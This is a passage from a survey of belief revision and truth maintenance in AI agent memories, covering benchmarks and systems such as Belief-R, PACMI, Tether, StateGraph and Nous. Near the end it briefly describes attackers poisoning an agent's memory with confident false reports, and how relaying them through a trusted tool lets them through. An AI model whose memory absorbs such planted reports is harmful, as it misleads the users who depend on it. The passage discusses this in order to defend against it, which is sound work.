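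AGM has separate conditions for contraction, and one of them, recovery, is controversial. It requires that giving up a belief and then accepting it again restore everything the agent believed before. Suppose a reader believes that a coin is copper because a catalogue lists it as copper, and concludes that it is metal. The reader then learns that the catalogue is a work of fiction and gives up both beliefs. Later, a friend confirms that the coin is metal. Recovery would bring back the belief that it is copper, although the only source for that belief was fiction. A truth maintenance system would leave that belief out, because its recorded reason still fails.

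Practical systems can only approximate AGM. K is usually infinite, and Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Most programs work with a finite list of basic beliefs instead of K.

### Belief-R and the library

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested whether language models can withdraw a conclusion when given new information. One example begins with two statements: a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has an essay to finish. Models with more than about 6 billion parameters usually concluded that she would study late. The researchers then added a third statement.

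- In one version, she will study late if the library stays open. This suggests that the library might close, so she may or may not study late.
- In the other, she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This gives another reason to study, so the original conclusion stands.

The test, called Belief-R, has 1,074 questions where the model should change its answer and 670 where it should keep it. The main score is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds. The best of about 30 models scored only about 50 per cent. A model that reasoned perfectly at the first step and then never changed its answers would also score 50, because it would get all of the second kind right and none of the first. Models that were better at changing answers tended to be worse at keeping them, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help significantly.

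The result partly reflects how people read the question. In strict logic, the statement about opening hours adds a second sufficient condition without changing the first, so the woman will still study late. The question was even about what "necessarily" had to follow. Wilie and colleagues took the correct answers from crowd workers, keeping only questions on which at least four out of five agreed. Some models may therefore have failed by being too literal. But a belief store needs unstated common sense, such as the knowledge that nobody can study in a closed library.

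These were all models from 2024 or earlier. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changes one premise of a logic problem and reports that small models (up to about 4 billion parameters) often fail on the changed problem even when they reason well about fixed premises. Some kept an outdated answer, while others changed an answer that should have stayed the same or declined to commit to any answer. *DERELAB* (2026) uses whole conversations, in which later facts can defeat a conclusion and then reinstate it.

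### Facts about users and beliefs of models

Most recent work on revision concerns the memories of AI agents, which record facts about users and tasks. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes a memory out of date without contradicting it. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked models whether the user still cycles to work, requested a maintenance plan for the bike the user supposedly rides every day, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning the cycling or the injury. The best model handled 55.2 per cent of these questions and requests correctly.

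Some of the scenarios treat a likely inference as certain. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but they might only be staying elsewhere for a while, so "uncertain" seems a better label.

A memory of this kind differs from a store of beliefs elicited from a model. The user's old commute was true at the time, so the system should keep it as history, while the belief that pennies are iron was never true. A model also has no prior belief about a stranger's commute, but a frozen model that believes pennies are iron will still believe it after the correction and may produce the same conclusions again when queried. The agent-memory systems described below therefore test how to withdraw stored conclusions, but not how to stop a model from regenerating them.

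### When the system knows the links

Three 2026 papers with Yiqi Wang as lead author and several co-authors in common apply truth maintenance to agents' memories. They differ mainly in how the system identifies which memories depend on which.

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) supply the links in advance. When new evidence arrives, a language model selects the memory that the evidence replaces, and a program follows the links from that memory. Suppose an agent has recorded that a hotel has rooms, concluded that the hotel is suitable, and decided to book it. If the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the memory as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical. It keeps the text of all three, so it can still answer questions about the past.

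The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a version of the memory system A-MEM. The whole difference came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. Most of PACMI's advantage on those questions came from a separate step that checks for such assumptions, and removing it raised errors from 3 to 50. Without the cascade from one memory to the next, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

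The cascade could make little difference, because each case contained only six memories and the answering model usually received most of the relevant ones. PACMI never wrongly withdrew a memory, but the test could hardly have detected a tendency to do so, because every memory that depended on the replaced one really was affected, and none was like belief 4 in the penny example.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Tether, a system for agents that publish software and other products. Tether records the links between a conclusion and its reasons when the agent reaches the conclusion, while the reasons are still available. A typical agent checks that a software library is safe and remembers the result. The library uses a model that was digitally signed with a key. Twenty-two sessions later, someone mentions that the key is no longer valid. The notice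 doesn't name the library, so a search for memories about the library won't find it.

Tether stores the exact versions of the items that each check relied on. Before showing a memory to the agent, it searches the whole store for failures further up the chain of dependencies and marks any affected result as unsettled, which means the agent has to check the item again. The researchers tested this in simulated conversations with GPT-6 Luna. Every column of the table but the last covers requests to publish items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The last column covers all items.

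| Memory | Unsafe items published (%) | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all earlier results withdrawn after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

The 61.9 per cent is so worrying because every memory of the agent with unlinked facts had been true when the agent wrote it. Withdrawing all earlier results was as safe as Tether but took about a third more checks.

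Tether also withdrew 9.6 per cent of the results that were still valid, because it requires a new check whenever a newer version of something a result relied on appears. This caused no unsafe publications, but the agent had to repeat the check every time it needed one of those results.

Missing links were much more dangerous. When users mentioned a dependency in a session before the check, Tether recorded 84.0 per cent of the links and the agent published 9.4 per cent of the unsafe items. When users mentioned it two sessions after the check, Tether recorded 65.8 per cent of the links and the agent published 22.1 per cent of the unsafe items. Across this test, the agent published only 1 of 370 unsafe items when the chain was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

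The results also depend on which language model writes the memories. When the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote them, the agent published 30.1 per cent of the unsafe items using Tether. It published almost none using A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0, but only because it ignored their memories and checked nearly everything.

### When the system has to find the links

People often leave out the connection between two facts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, describe an agent that plans a review for 3 pm on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the belief that they are free, but doesn't mention the review.

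The StateGraph system looks for possible links between memories that concern the same task, share a time period or contain words such as "because". It then asks a language model whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer valid and nothing else had changed, and uses the answer to determine the kind of link.

- If the second memory would fail, the link is strict. When the first memory fails later, StateGraph looks for other support, and withdraws the second if it finds none.
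- If the first memory is only part of the support, the link is weak. StateGraph marks the second memory as uncertain unless other support settles it.
- If nothing would change, the memories are merely about the same subject, and StateGraph discards the link.

These rules would give the right result for all five beliefs about the penny. The researchers wrote 50 cases to test the rules and ran each system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first three columns of figures give F1 for finding the memories to withdraw, grouped by how many steps the memories are from the original change.

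| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | Wrongly withdrawn (%) | Wrongly kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2 | 44.1 |
| Model reads the full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1 | 33.8 |
| CUPMem, the system from *STALE* | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6 | 29.6 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

The tests on links and support prevented many wrong withdrawals. The rate of these rose from 5.2 to 19.0 per cent when StateGraph didn't check whether the second memory would survive, to 21.0 per cent when it didn't look for other support, and to 25.0 per cent when it withdrew every memory it could reach.

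The exact figures don't deserve much weight. Those for each number of steps come from only 10 to 15 cases, which StateGraph's developers wrote themselves. They also tested a reimplementation of CUPMem and didn't record how many times they ran each system. StateGraph's initial search found only 62.5 per cent of the true links. Even people had trouble with the task, as annotators agreed only moderately on the type of link (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the independently written *STALE* questions, StateGraph scored 52.0 per cent and CUPMem 51.7.

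*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that leave a team and return after the others have changed its plans. The TRACE system decides which of a returning agent's memories it may still act on. In one test, an agent that restored all its old memories kept outdated ones, and an agent that started afresh lost the valid ones. TRACE made 92.6 to 98.3 per cent of the valid information available, depending on the model, and rejected at least 98.4 per cent of the invalid information.

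On the *STALE* scenarios in which a change to one fact undermines another, TRACE scored 52.3 per cent with a Qwen model, compared with 30.0 for the best of five simpler methods. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem scored 80.6 per cent to TRACE's 58.9, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE did not consistently help when updates stated outright what they replaced. Tracking dependencies therefore seems most useful when people leave the consequences of a change unstated, as they usually do when those consequences are common sense.

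### Weighing the source of a correction

The AGM condition of success requires the agent to accept every new statement, which is risky when users can be wrong. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that holds a probability for each possible value of a fact. A new report changes the probabilities according to its reliability r:

new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × L(v)

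L(v) is r if v is the reported value and (1 − r) ÷ (n − 1) otherwise, where n is the number of possible values. Suppose Nous gives iron a probability of 0.9 and copper 0.1. A report of copper with a reliability of 0.95 raises copper to 0.68, and a second such report raises it to 0.98.

Nous doesn't record links between facts, so changing a penny's material would leave a separate entry about magnets unchanged. It helps with the earlier decision of whether to accept a correction by estimating reliability from wording, so "confirmed" scores higher than "I think".

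On ordinary questions about long conversations, this did about as well as keeping the latest value. On 60 invented scenarios with conflicting statements, Nous was always right in the four realistic types, while keeping the latest value was right 67 per cent of the time and a language model that read every statement was right 90 per cent of the time. In the fifth type, where false statements sounded confident and true ones hesitant, Nous was always wrong. Singh built the realistic scenarios so that confident statements were usually true, so the perfect score shows only that the method works when this is so.

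An attacker can easily sound confident, so Singh also capped reliability according to where a statement came from. With a cap of 0.2 on untrusted sources, 50 false reports could not overturn a belief that four trusted reports had established. This is because, under the formula, when there are two possible values, any report with a reliability below 0.5 lowers the probability of the value it reports. In the penny example, a report of copper with a reliability of 0.2 would lower the probability of copper from 0.10 to 0.03.

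The same arithmetic also hinders true corrections from untrusted sources. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average. False reports got through every time if they passed through a trusted tool first, unless the system traced them to their origin. Singh simulated this tracing but did not build it.

### Checking answers to many questions about one case

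Salla and colleagues instead used a solver to keep a model's answers consistent across a series of questions about the same facts. They wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access rules, and grouped the questions into sets of about five. The model labels each statement according to whether it follows from the file, contradicts it or is unknown.

1. The model translates its answer into a logical statement, or commitment. "Unknown" commits it to nothing.
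2. The solver checks whether the commitments so far can all be true together with the case file.
3. If they can't, the solver picks out a group of commitments that conflict.
4. The model sees this group and proposes a repair. It can change or weaken its latest answer, or take back earlier ones. The system prefers repairs that take back as few earlier answers as possible.

In one example, a model's first answer is that two meetings can overlap, and its second is that the room's capacity is respected, although overlapping meetings would exceed it. The repair changes the first answer to "unknown".

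The table gives the results for two of the five models that the researchers tested most fully.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Sets with no contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answers | 80 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority vote over 20 attempts | 86 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver with repair | 85 | 94 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, direct answers | 74 | 46 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, majority vote over 20 attempts | 80 | 53 |
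| Mixtral 8x22B, solver with repair | 79 | 88 |

As with REFLEX, consistency improved far more than accuracy. Voting was slightly more accurate than the solver but left many more contradictions and took longer. The share of "unknown" answers barely changed, so it does not explain the improved consistency. The exact figures are less certain, because DeepSeek-R1 starts at 68 per cent accuracy and 62 per cent consistency in a second comparison in the same paper, although the improvement from the solver is similarly large.

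Some of the remaining errors arose because the translation into logic was wrong, as it was in about 7 per cent of cases in a manual check, or because the solver sometimes ran out of time. The system usually defaulted to "unknown" in these cases. The preference for keeping earlier answers could also let an early mistake override a later correct answer, but Salla and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

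The solver detects contradictions, whereas truth maintenance checks whether each belief still has a reason behind it. If a belief store contains the claims that a penny is copper and that a magnet will pick it up, a solver finds no contradiction unless it also has a rule that magnets don't attract copper. A truth maintenance system would withdraw the claim about the magnet without that rule. Salla and colleagues' case files contain all the necessary rules, but a collection of everyday beliefs usually won't.

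### Corrections written into the weights

Developers can also try to correct the model itself by editing its weights. The edit should change every answer that depends on the old belief. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call these further changes ripple effects. For example, a model edited to believe that pennies are copper should stop saying that a magnet will pick one up.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong et al., 2023) tested edited models with questions that take several steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out in the StateGraph paper that this test and the one by Cohen and colleagues show a model can recall a changed fact without working out what follows from it.

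Editing a model's weights produces no record of which beliefs support which others, so developers can look for missed consequences only by asking the model more questions. The old fact may also remain alongside the new one. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on changed versions of invented facts, the models then endorsed both the original and the changed versions.
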